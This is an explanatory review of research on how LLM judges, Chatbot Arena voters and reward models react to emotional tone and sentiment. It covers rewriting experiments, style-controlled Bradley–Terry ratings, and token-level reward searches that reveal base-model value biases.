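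When the worse answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the median 2026 judge kept 98% or 99% of its verdicts, depending on the tone. This doesn't establish that judges ignore tone, because a judge with a strong bias against emotional answers would produce the same result. It had already rejected the worse answer, and making that answer angry, for example, would only lower its rating further. The bias can overturn a verdict only when the better answer is the emotional one.

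GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 94% to 98% when the worse answer was written in emotional tones, but fell to 18% when the better answer was written in the same tones. The excess of 38 per 100 is an average over both placements, so it understates the effect of an emotional tone on a good answer.

A cue that judges favor, by contrast, causes errors when it is added to the worse answer. If judges favored cheerfulness, for example, they might wrongly choose the worse answer because of its cheerful tone. A test therefore has to try the cue on both the better and the worse answer, unless it is already clear which way the judge leans.

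Results for the worse answer are still useful because they could show judges rewarding a change in tone. The median 2026 judge had chosen the worse answer only about 3% of the time, so that share could hardly fall but could easily have risen. Cheerful rewrites changed about 2% of verdicts. Any appeal cheerfulness has for these judges was too weak to make up for a less clear explanation. It might still decide between two answers of equal quality, which neither study tested.

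### Typed decision models

TDMs react to tone about as strongly as LLM judges do. The excess of the eight models ranged from 24 per 100 for Solar Decide to 39 for Kev 4B. Tone had the largest effect on them of the study's twelve tests. All eight still counted as biased by tone when the researchers tried two other request formats, and when they raised the threshold for a bias from 5 to 10 per 100.

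When the better answer was rewritten in the other tone, the median TDM's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The accuracy of Jev, the commercial model from TypeSafe, fell from 100% to 27%.

Five of the eight are versions of models from the Qwen family, so their agreement doesn't count as eight independent results. Perplexity Decider and Clef both come from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the LLM judges. Their excess was 29 each, compared with 35 for Qwen, so turning the model into a TDM did not make it more sensitive to tone. But both were more sensitive than Qwen to a sentence claiming that most people preferred one answer, which changed 26 or 27 of their verdicts per 100, compared with 6 for Qwen.

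The probabilities that TDMs return show how confident each original verdict was. In most of the tests, irrelevant cues mainly changed low-confidence verdicts, and only 3% of verdicts with a probability above 0.9 changed. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone overturned about half of these high-confidence verdicts. A system that accepts a TDM's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger judge would therefore not reliably catch this error, and the tone would probably affect the stronger judge too.

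Calibration on ordinary answers is also a poor predictor of how a model will handle an angry one. On the original maths and science questions, Jev's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, yet its excess for tone was 37.

A tone can also move the probability without changing the verdict. On roughly a fifth of all prompts, the median TDM kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10. This shift would matter if a developer used the probability as a reward in training, but not if only the winner counts. The study did not test reward models, which Zhou and colleagues included in their tests with emotional rewrites.

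In one of the alternative formats, the TDMs answered a separate question for each of the six criteria. Averaged over both placements, an emotional tone lowered the probability of the answer that had it by 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.25 for accuracy. The drop was smallest for creativity, at 0.14. A drop in helpfulness is easy to defend if the answer insults the user, but the drop in accuracy is harder to defend because the rewrite instructions said to leave the content and conclusion unchanged. The tone seems to lower the TDMs' general assessment of the answer, which then affects every criterion.

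### Negativity, emotion or lost clarity?

Much of the judges' reaction seems to be to emotion of any kind, with a further penalty for negative emotion. They stopped preferring a better answer about 75% to 80% of the time when it was sad, fearful or angry, but also 44% of the time when it was cheerful.

We can't find the size of that further penalty by subtracting 44 from 80. Neither study included a neutral rewrite, in which GPT-4-Turbo would rephrase the better answer without adding emotion. Rephrasing alone might change some verdicts, and if so, all four figures are too high. The cheerful rewrites may also have been milder than the angry ones, or less out of place in a maths solution. A fearful rewrite has a separate problem, because an answer that sounds frightened may also sound unsure.

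Loss of clarity is the more serious problem. The two original answers were equally correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer and more coherent. If an emotional rewrite adds exclamations and rhetorical questions between the steps of a calculation, the better answer loses some of that clarity and coherence, and the judge may be right to change its verdict for that reason alone. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only rewrites that keep clarity fixed could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

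The worse answers make the comparison even harder to interpret. Several of the published examples use slang or jokes, such as the pen that costs "a dollar, dude", and another describes a longer walk across a zoo as an "elongated duration of ambulation". The judges may therefore have originally preferred the better answers partly for their plain style. If so, the rewrites removed that advantage and left the judges to choose between an angry answer and a chatty one, rather than between a clear answer and a muddled one, which could explain why so many verdicts changed at once.

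The angry car answer suggests that clarity doesn't fully explain how the judges react. It still gives the blue car's price, the $40 reduction, the red car's price and the total, in that order, and is easy to follow. But that is one example, and nobody has measured the clarity of the other rewrites.

Human raters did not judge the same pairs either. Ye and colleagues designed CALM to work without human assessments, which they considered expensive and subjective, and Lukassen's team added none. The judges plainly fail the invariance standard, but it is unknown whether they also fail the agreement standard. People might reject an insulting maths tutor as often as the judges do, or they might accept a cheerful one that the judges reject.

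The type of question also limits the results. All 150 questions have a definite answer, such as the price of a pen, and a sad or fearful tone adds little to such an answer. A judge might treat a cheerful tone differently in a travel recommendation, or a sad one in a letter of condolence. Lukassen and colleagues caution that judgements made without a reference answer may depend more on tone, and that their results may not apply to such judgements.

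Some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. In a statistical model of the changed verdicts, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between judges. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that either some questions are hard for any model that acts as a judge or some rewrites altered more than the tone. They add that only human judgements of the same items could distinguish between these explanations.

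The 90% figure is less informative than it sounds, because the statistical model has no separate term for the tone or for which answer was rewritten. An angry rewrite of the better answer changes most judges' verdicts, while a rewrite of the worse answer in any tone changes hardly any, and this difference is included in the model's prompt effect. When one 2026 judge changed its verdict on a prompt, another did so 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. If judges reacted independently, each at the median rate for that tone and rewritten answer, the figures would still be about 70% and 16%. The observed gap is wider, which suggests that the particular rewrite also matters, but only moderately.

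A comparison among the TDMs avoids most of this problem because it averages over the versions of each question. Tone tended to move the models' probabilities most on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 between models, the highest of the eleven tests compared. Reading the rewrites at the top and bottom of that ranking would be an easy first check on whether the most damaging ones are also the least clear.

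## Human votes compared with LLM verdicts

The rewriting experiments showed how LLM judges react to tone, but nobody asked people about the same pairs. People have, however, voted on many ordinary answers that nobody rewrote, including replies to more than a million questions on Chatbot Arena by 2024. Researchers can use such votes to estimate how much people favour a tone, and can estimate the same for LLM judges. On average, voters slightly prefer positive answers. LLM judges' preference is closer to zero, although one of the two studies comparing them with people gives mixed results.

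### Fitting tone and quality together

Cheerful answers might win more votes simply because the better chatbots happen to be cheerful. To separate the two, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. For a vote between chatbots A and B, it becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

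βA and βB are the ratings of the two chatbots. Each z is the difference between their answers on one feature, such as length or tone, and each γ is how strongly that feature affects votes. If every γ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with one rating for each chatbot instead of one reward for each answer. If the γ for cheerfulness is positive, voters tend to pick the more cheerful answer when the two chatbots are otherwise equal. The βs estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers matched on every feature in the formula.

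A computer finds the ratings and the pulls at the same time by choosing the values that best predict the votes. In the 100 invented votes below, z is 1 if only A's answer is cheerful, −1 if only B's is, and 0 otherwise.

| Cheerful answer | Votes | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 60 | 36 |
| Both or neither | 30 | 15 |
| Only B's | 10 | 4 |

A wins 55 votes, so its rating under the ordinary formula is 0.20 higher than B's. But A's lead comes entirely from being cheerful more often. A has no advantage when the tones match, and the cheerful answer wins 60% of the remaining votes. Adding tone to the formula makes the two ratings equal and gives a γ of 0.41.

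The method needs chatbots whose tone varies. If A were always cheerful and B never were, votes between them wouldn't be enough to separate A's quality from its tone, and the effect of cheerfulness would have to be estimated from votes on other chatbots. The formula also assumes that cheerfulness has the same effect on votes whichever chatbot uses it, although voters may well enjoy one chatbot's jokes and not another's.

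Li's team started with length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold text and lists). They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so that the same difference counts for more when the answers are short. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 by only 0.02. Length had by far the largest effect. With these features in the formula, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

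### Sentiment Control

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and the number of emojis. LMArena, now called Arena, ran the voting site by then. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each chatbot's side of a conversation one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". It was told to judge only the chatbot's manner and ignore how pleasant the subject was.

After the adjustment for tone, emojis, length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more neutrally, rose. Because the adjustment covered all these features at once, the changes don't show how much of each model's rank came from its tone.

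The coefficients give a better idea. The second column comes from a fit that left out length and formatting.

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Controlling for length and formatting reduces the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third, so some of the apparent appeal of enthusiastic answers comes from their length or formatting. Emojis have almost no effect of their own, contrary to what LMArena had expected.

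Length looks about eight times as important as a very positive tone, but this depends on the units. If one unit is a standard deviation, a common way to make such coefficients comparable, then an extra unit of length moves an even vote to 56%, and an extra unit of "very positive" moves it to 50.7%. Standard deviations also make rare tones look weak. If one answer in 100 were very negative, and that tone moved an even vote to 62%, its coefficient would be only about 0.07, because the tone is absent from nearly all the votes.

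LMArena also counted how often each tone beat each of the others. Each row gives the percentage of votes that the tone on the left won.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |

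These differences are much larger than the coefficients imply, partly because the table isn't adjusted for which chatbots wrote the answers. If strong chatbots are usually upbeat, the figure for "very positive" also reflects their other strengths.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that these are often replies to requests such as "Roast me", where users reward a chatbot for being as rude as they asked. That is plausible, but voters may also have liked some of these answers for being blunt and right. In Arena's own example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

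The other examples have the opposite problem, since a voter could reject both without caring about tone. The "negative" one lectures the user about a redundant word in a riddle, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters when she has one. The "neutral" one is supposed to be a ten-word sentence but has nine.

### The leaderboard in 2026

As of late October 2026, Arena doesn't appear to adjust its rankings for tone. The post about Sentiment Control still describes the adjustment as coming "soon". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to 26 October 2026, lists other additions to the ranking formula but not this one. In May 2026, for example, Arena began including votes from comparisons that start partway through a chat with one model, when the site brings in a second. It added one term for these voters' preference for the answer on the left, and another for the advantage of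 models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ratings still use style control, except on the search leaderboard. Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affects votes differently there and returned to the ordinary formula while it investigated. On the other leaderboards, a chatbot can presumably still gain some votes by becoming more cheerful, but not the part of the gain that comes from longer answers or more formatting.

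### Voters and judges on one scale

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, used the same kind of formula to compare people with LLM judges. They write the rating of a chatbot in a particular vote as

rating = base rating + α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + …

where each f measures a feature of the chatbot's answer and each α is the value of that feature in rating points. (Their full formula also lets a chatbot's rating vary by task.) The sentiment feature is the score for "positive", from 0 to 1, that comes from a classifier built for tweets.

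They fitted the formula once to human votes from Chatbot Arena and once to LLM judges' verdicts from WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. To measure a feature's typical influence, they multiplied its α by the average difference between the two answers.

| Feature | Human voters | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40.8 ± 2.3 | 48.5 ± 1.4 |
| Second position | 2.7 ± 2.4 | 37.5 ± 1.1 |
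| Formality | −15.2 ± 1.4 | −4.3 ± 0.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.9 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 0.7 |
| Repetitiveness | −4.6 ± 1.8 | 9.1 ± 1.0 |
| Readability | 10.8 ± 1.8 | −3.9 ± 1.0 |

People favoured positive, informal and readable answers. The LLM judges had no measurable preference for positive answers, disliked formality less than people did, and slightly preferred text that was harder to read.

How much is 7.9 points worth? In the formula printed in the paper, a chatbot's strength is exp(R/400), where R is its rating. A lead of 7.9 points therefore gives a win probability of

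1 / (1 + exp(−7.9/400)) = 50.5%

The related Elo ratings in chess use powers of 10 instead of e, and so does the Arena leaderboard. If the points are on that scale, the figure is 51.1%. On either scale, the typical difference in positivity changes about one human vote in a hundred or fewer, and the probability for the LLM judges is below 50.1%.

The average is small partly because most pairs of answers are about equally positive. They typically differ by only 0.14 on the classifier's scale (7.9 divided by the human α of 57.4). An answer with a score of 1 would lead an answer with a score of 0 by 57 points, enough to win 53.6% of votes, or 58.2% on the Elo scale. That lead is larger than the 50 points that separated the best chatbot on the leaderboard from the tenth best. For the judges, the same difference in scores gave a lead of only 4.3 ± 6.5 points.

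Voters and judges clearly differed, but they evaluated different answers to different questions. Many people visit Chatbot Arena for fun, and cheerfulness may matter more there than in WildBench's difficult tasks. A fairer comparison would have the judges grade the same answers that people voted on.

A calm answer and an angry one can both score near 0 for "positive", so the results don't show whether judges penalise anger. The classifier also reads the whole text, so its score may reflect an unpleasant subject rather than an unpleasant manner. For example, a gentle explanation of a cancer diagnosis could easily score as less positive than a curt pancake recipe.

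### Bridge: modelling the gap directly

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, did compare people and judges on the same answers. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people's opinion of an answer follows a hidden score Zʰ, and that an LLM judge's score Zˡ is related to it by

Zˡ = β × Zʰ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a feature of the answer or, for a pair, the difference in that feature between the two answers. β measures how strongly the judge's score follows the human score, and each γ measures how much a feature shifts the judge's score away from it. A positive γ means the judge favours the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means it favours the feature less. A γ of zero means the judge and people favour the feature equally, even if both favour it strongly.

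Neither score is directly visible, so Maia Polo's team recover them in steps. They first find the probability that the judge gives to each possible grade, either by reading it from the model's output or by asking for a grade 50 times and counting. They then convert these probabilities into Zˡ. With only two grades, "good" and "bad", Zˡ is the log-odds: a judge that says "good" 80% of the time has a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Finally, they rearrange the equation to

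Zʰ = (Zˡ − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − …) / β

and choose the values of β and γ that best predict the grades people actually gave. The same step also sets the cut-offs between one human grade and the next.

Suppose that β is 1, the cut-off is zero and the only feature is positivity, with a γ of −0.2. If an answer is one standard deviation more positive than average and the judge's score for it is 1.39, the judge has slightly undervalued its positivity, so its human score is 1.39 + 0.2 = 1.59. People should then call the answer good about 83% of the time.

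Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on two sets of human judgements. They used about 2,800 ratings from BigGen Bench, in which people rate single answers from 1 to 5 against detailed criteria, and 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They began with 47 features and merged those that were closely correlated, but four measures of sentiment remained separate. The table gives the range of γ across the six judges.

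| Measure of sentiment | BigGen Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive wording | −0.31 to −0.12 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Overall sentiment, from a word list | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Tone, as scored by GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Polarity, from a second word list | −0.04 to 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

On BigGen Bench, people valued positive wording more than any of the six LLM judges did. After a correction for testing many features at once, the difference was still statistically significant at the 5% level for five judges and at the 10% level for GPT-4.1. Maia Polo and colleagues compare this difference to people's stronger preference for creative and engaging answers on Chatbot Arena.

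But γ was significantly positive for two of the other measures, the word-list score for overall sentiment (for three judges) and GPT-4o-mini's tone score (for GPT-4.1-nano). Since a more positive answer will usually score higher on all four measures, the coefficients partly cancel. If an answer were one standard deviation higher on every measure, the four γs would add up to between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the judge, so the judges would give its positivity very slightly more weight than people do. The first row alone is therefore not good evidence that judges undervalue a positive tone.

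On Chatbot Arena, none of the sentiment results was significant after the correction. GPT-4o-mini's tone score was closest to significance, and its sign again suggests that the judges liked positive answers more than voters did. This appears to contradict *Polyrating*, which found that only the voters liked them. The two studies used different judges, and Bridge includes a feature for how creative and engaging an answer is, which people valued much more than judges did. If engaging answers are also positive, part of voters' preference for positive answers may be counted under "engaging" in Bridge and under "sentiment" in *Polyrating*.

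The studies' results also conflict on length, which is far easier to measure than tone. Dekoninck and colleagues found that judges rewarded longer answers more than people did, while Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six judges rewarded them less. Neither study's result for tone therefore deserves much confidence on its own.

### Tone, quality and the choice of voters

In all these estimates, the tone of an answer depended on what the chatbot was saying. A chatbot may sound enthusiastic when it solves a problem and apologise when it fails. The Bradley–Terry formula adjusts for each chatbot's average quality, but not for differences in quality between its answers.

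For example, suppose a chatbot succeeds on half of its questions, and voters, who don't care about tone, choose it 70% of the time when it succeeds and 30% when it fails. If the chatbot is cheerful in 60% of its successful answers and 40% of its failures, its cheerful answers will win 54% of votes and the others 46%. The formula will then show a preference for cheerfulness that doesn't exist. Both Arena and Maia Polo and colleagues caution that unmeasured differences of this kind may affect their results.

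When features occur together, the fit can also attribute an effect to the wrong one. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headers. Bridge estimated a γ of −1.0 for headers, with a large margin of error, and −3.1 for lists, which weren't in the instruction. Perhaps the judge did penalise lists as well, since answers with headers often contain them. When the researchers instead changed the scores directly, Bridge recovered the size of the change exactly. Tone is harder to isolate than headers because it overlaps with friendliness, informality, confidence and enthusiasm.

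The tone labels are another source of error. LMArena's came from Gemini, and one of Bridge's sentiment scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the six judges. A model that rates an answer as poor might also label its tone as more negative than a person would, so the label would partly reflect quality. Random labelling mistakes, by contrast, usually make the estimated effect of tone too small. They could explain some of the small effects in *Polyrating*, but probably not the whole difference between voters and judges, because the same classifier labelled both sets of answers.

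Voters aren't a neutral standard either, because visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to take part, write their own questions and may not check the answers. In the figures from Dekoninck and colleagues, the judges come closer than the voters to the invariance standard, but under the agreement standard the same judges give positive answers too little credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method involves a similar choice, because what counts as a distortion to remove is partly a matter of interpretation.

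### Why rewriting has such a large effect

In the October 2026 experiment, an emotional rewrite of the better answer reduced the median judge's accuracy from 97% to 30%. That is a change of about 1,700 points on the scale printed in *Polyrating*, where the judges' reaction to the full range of positive sentiment is about 4 points. Differences between the judges are very unlikely to explain this gap, because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reacted to the rewrites about as strongly as the newer models did.

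This is probably largely because the rewrites contain tones that chatbots rarely use. Few chatbots would answer an arithmetic question with "Do I have to spell it out for you?", so ordinary votes and verdicts are little evidence of how people or LLM judges would react to it. People's choices can also be lopsided when ordinary answers differ sharply in tone. For example, very positive answers won 78% of votes against negative ones.

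The rewritten pairs were also unusually similar in other ways, since both answers were correct. Suppose a pleasant tone adds one point to an answer's appeal, and the other differences between two answers follow a bell curve centred on zero. The pleasant answer wins 54% of the time if those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 84% of the time if the standard deviation is 1 point. The same reaction to tone can therefore look weak among the varied answers on a leaderboard and strong in an experiment that holds most other things constant.

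A single coefficient for all requests can also hide strong reactions. It could be close to zero if judges reward warmth in replies to upset users but penalise it in maths solutions. The rewriting experiments covered only maths and science, and some of the effect they found may be due to the rewritten answers being less clear.

The small coefficients are therefore compatible with a strong bias against angry or frightened answers. They are harder to reconcile with the cheerful rewrites, which overturned 44% of the median judge's verdicts, because cheerful answers are common on leaderboards and the judges in *Polyrating* didn't penalise them. Perhaps the rewrites were much more effusive than chatbot answers usually are, or perhaps judges penalise cheerfulness only in technical answers.

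An experiment could test these explanations by showing voters and LLM judges the same answers in randomly chosen tones, on both technical and personal questions. In 2024, Li and colleagues said they hoped to run similar randomised trials for length and formatting.

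## How reward models score positive and negative words

Reward models score any text, however short, so a researcher can ask a question, supply a single word as the answer, and check whether pleasant words score higher than unpleasant ones. This test is simpler than rewriting an answer in another tone, which can make it less clear, or analyzing ordinary votes, which mix tone with everything else that makes an answer good. Swapping one word for another doesn't affect clarity or formatting, and a single word has hardly any tone, so the test measures how a reward model reacts to the valence of content.

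### Trying every word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. They used a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by reward.

A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. It includes words and pieces of words from several languages, emoji and fragments of code. Because the search covers the whole list, it can't miss the highest- or lowest-scoring one-token reply. Searching every longer reply quickly becomes impractical, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token replies.

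The researchers applied the method to ten open reward models from five developers. In January 2025, nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built from Gemma 2 language models and six from Llama 3 models.

A form of "love" ranked first in eight models, "LIFE" in one and "freedom" in another. "Happiness", "joy" and "peace" were also common near the top. One model gave high scores to "sonder", a word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In another, the second-ranked item was the control marker for the end of a text.

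The lowest-scoring tokens included many words for murder, rape and terrorism, along with slurs and obscenities, but not all of them were negative. The model that ranked "freedom" first ranked ".assertFalse", a fragment of code, last. The bottom twenty of one large Gemma-based model included "airlines" and "semesters", and that of one Llama-based model included both "Democrats" and "Republicans".

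### Steeper among positive words

Christian and colleagues used two word lists to relate the rewards to valence. The Bing list labels each word positive or negative, and AFINN-111 rates words from −5 to +5. On both lists, positive words received higher rewards.

The question partly explains this result. "Murder" is a bad answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a reward model with no valence bias would still score it below "love". That preference is therefore not evidence of bias.

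The size of the differences within each group is more informative. The researchers fitted one straight line to the positive words and another to the negative words:

reward = a + b × AFINN rating

The slope b is the change in reward for each one-point increase in a word's rating. If b were 0.5 among positive words and 0.2 among negative ones (invented figures), the model would separate good from very good more sharply than bad from very bad. A word rated +4 would score 1.5 points above a word rated +1, giving it an 82% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. A word rated −1 would score only 0.6 points above one rated −4, giving it a 65% chance.

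In eight of the ten reward models, the slope was steeper for positive words than for negative words. The average difference between the slopes was statistically significant (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05). If reward models had the negativity bias that Rozin and Royzman describe in people, the slope should be steeper for negative words.

The evidence is modest. A fair coin lands the same way at least eight times in ten tosses about 11% of the time, and the ten models aren't independent. Three come from the developer Skywork, and two of those are successive versions of the same model. The slopes also depend on AFINN's scale, which treats the step from −4 to −5 as equal to the step from +4 to +5.

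Word frequency also complicates the results, because positive words are more common in English and most of the reward models gave common words higher scores. After the researchers adjusted for valence, common words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models on the "greatest" question, but in only two on the "best thing ever" question. The valence slopes come from fits that don't account for frequency, so some of the slope among positive words may reflect how common those words are.

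### The same words as answers to the opposite question

The slope may be steep among positive words because the reward models respond more strongly to positive words in general, or because they respond more strongly to whichever words suit the question. To find out which, Christian and colleagues repeated the search with the question "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?"

The pattern reversed, with negative words scoring higher. The slope was also steeper among negative words on average, although only five of the ten models showed this difference. For "best", a near-synonym of "greatest", nine of the ten had a steeper slope among positive words. The models therefore seem to respond mainly to how suitable a word is as a response. The weaker reversal may mean that they also distinguish somewhat better among positive words than among negative ones, but ten related models are too few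 to establish this.

The researchers call this a framing effect and compare it to a human one. Suppose one holiday has strong attractions and strong drawbacks, while another is unremarkable in both respects. People tend to pick the first whether they are asked which to choose or which to cancel, because they look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting.

This could matter for training because developers usually ask human raters which answer is better and seldom which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where they need to distinguish harmful answers from merely poor ones. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A test would require collecting "which is worse?" judgements on the same answers and training a second reward model on them.

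The "best" and "worst" questions also help to distinguish a word that is unsuitable as an answer from one that a model penalises whatever the question. Many tokens scored low on both questions, rather than low on one and high on the other. These included code fragments, which answer neither question. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well on both.

Names of groups of people were often among the tokens that scored poorly as examples of both the greatest thing and the worst thing. Among the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share, one model gave its lowest combined score to "Jews" and another to "homosexual". Being a poor example of greatness would not explain why a word also scored lower than other irrelevant words as an example of the worst thing. The researchers attribute the low scores to preference data, where such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers,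 so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves.

Reward models may also penalise negative words in general, though more mildly. For one Gemma-based model, the researchers used an optimisation method to search for high- and low-scoring replies of a few tokens. The best three-token reply it found to the "greatest" question scored 9.4, while the best reply to the "worst" question contained the word "regret" and scored only 4.6. The researchers suggest this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where the question calls for it.

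The two scores aren't directly comparable, however, because only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring three-token replies avoids this problem, and it was also smaller for "worst", at 17.1 points against 22.0. But this result comes from a single model, and the search may not have found the true extremes.

### Comparison with human rankings

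The word lists don't show whether people would rank the same answers differently, so Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website that asks visitors which of two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items from 12,515 users. They gave the ten reward models the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

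They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.39), which means the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs, so the models' rankings were more similar to one another than to the human ranking.

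The models tended to favour emotional concepts, and five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models ranked both at about 320th on average. "Technology" was around 48th for people and 634th for the models. The largest gaps involved sex and identity. For example, people ranked the term "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

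Models agreed less with people at the negative end of the human ranking. τ was 0.08 for the 100 items people ranked lowest and 0.19 for the 100 they ranked highest. People put "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. The weaker agreement fits the idea that reward models distinguish poorly among bad answers to a positive question. People may also rank terrible things inconsistently, which would limit the agreement any model could reach.

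Judged by agreement with EloEverything's human rankings, these reward models score warm, abstract ideas too high and neutral things such as gravity too low. But the site's visitors are volunteers who see pictures of the items, and they may interpret "rank higher" as a question about importance or personal taste. The comparison also covers only the order of the items, so it doesn't show whether people's scores would have the same difference in slope between positive and negative words.

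### Love and freedom

The "freedom" model and one of the models that put "LOVE" first came from the same developer, but the "freedom" model was built from Llama and the other from Gemma. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether such differences are caused by the base model, the language model from which a developer builds the reward model.

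The researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. These preferences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the models differ in what they treat as good. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

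Words in both groups are mostly pleasant, so the difference in scores is between two kinds of pleasant words, not between positive and negative ones. Still, communion is close to what people mean by warmth, so a reward model's higher scores for a warm tone might also come partly from its base model.

### Evidence that the base model is the cause

Differences between published reward models are weak evidence by themselves, because developers also choose different data and training methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same preference in the language models before any reward training. They calculated how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to produce each word in answer to the same questions. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

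They also described the difference between the two language models as a reward, by rearranging the earlier formula for the optimum of training with a drift penalty of strength λ:

reward = λ × ln(new probability / old probability) + constant

If Gemma is the old model and Llama the new one, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Taken literally, it gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce, because a tiny probability divided by a far tinier one is still a large number. The researchers therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

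score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. A word with probabilities of 10% and 40% scores 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but scores only about 0.000003.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and those ten words showed the largest changes on the measure. In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

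The most direct evidence comes from new reward models that Christian and colleagues trained from the instruction-following versions of the same two small models, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model moved towards agency words and the Llama-based one towards communion words, but the gap never closed.

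Only the base model differed in this experiment, which is good evidence that the base model causes the gap. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the base model is responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in training text, design and vocabulary, and the two models also differed somewhat in size.

### How much data removes the difference

The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. The choice of collection made little difference.

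This figure applies to two small base models and one pair of values. A third reward model, which the researchers built on Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the Llama-based model was still present at 106,000 training pairs, and the difference didn't narrow at all during training on the Skywork data.

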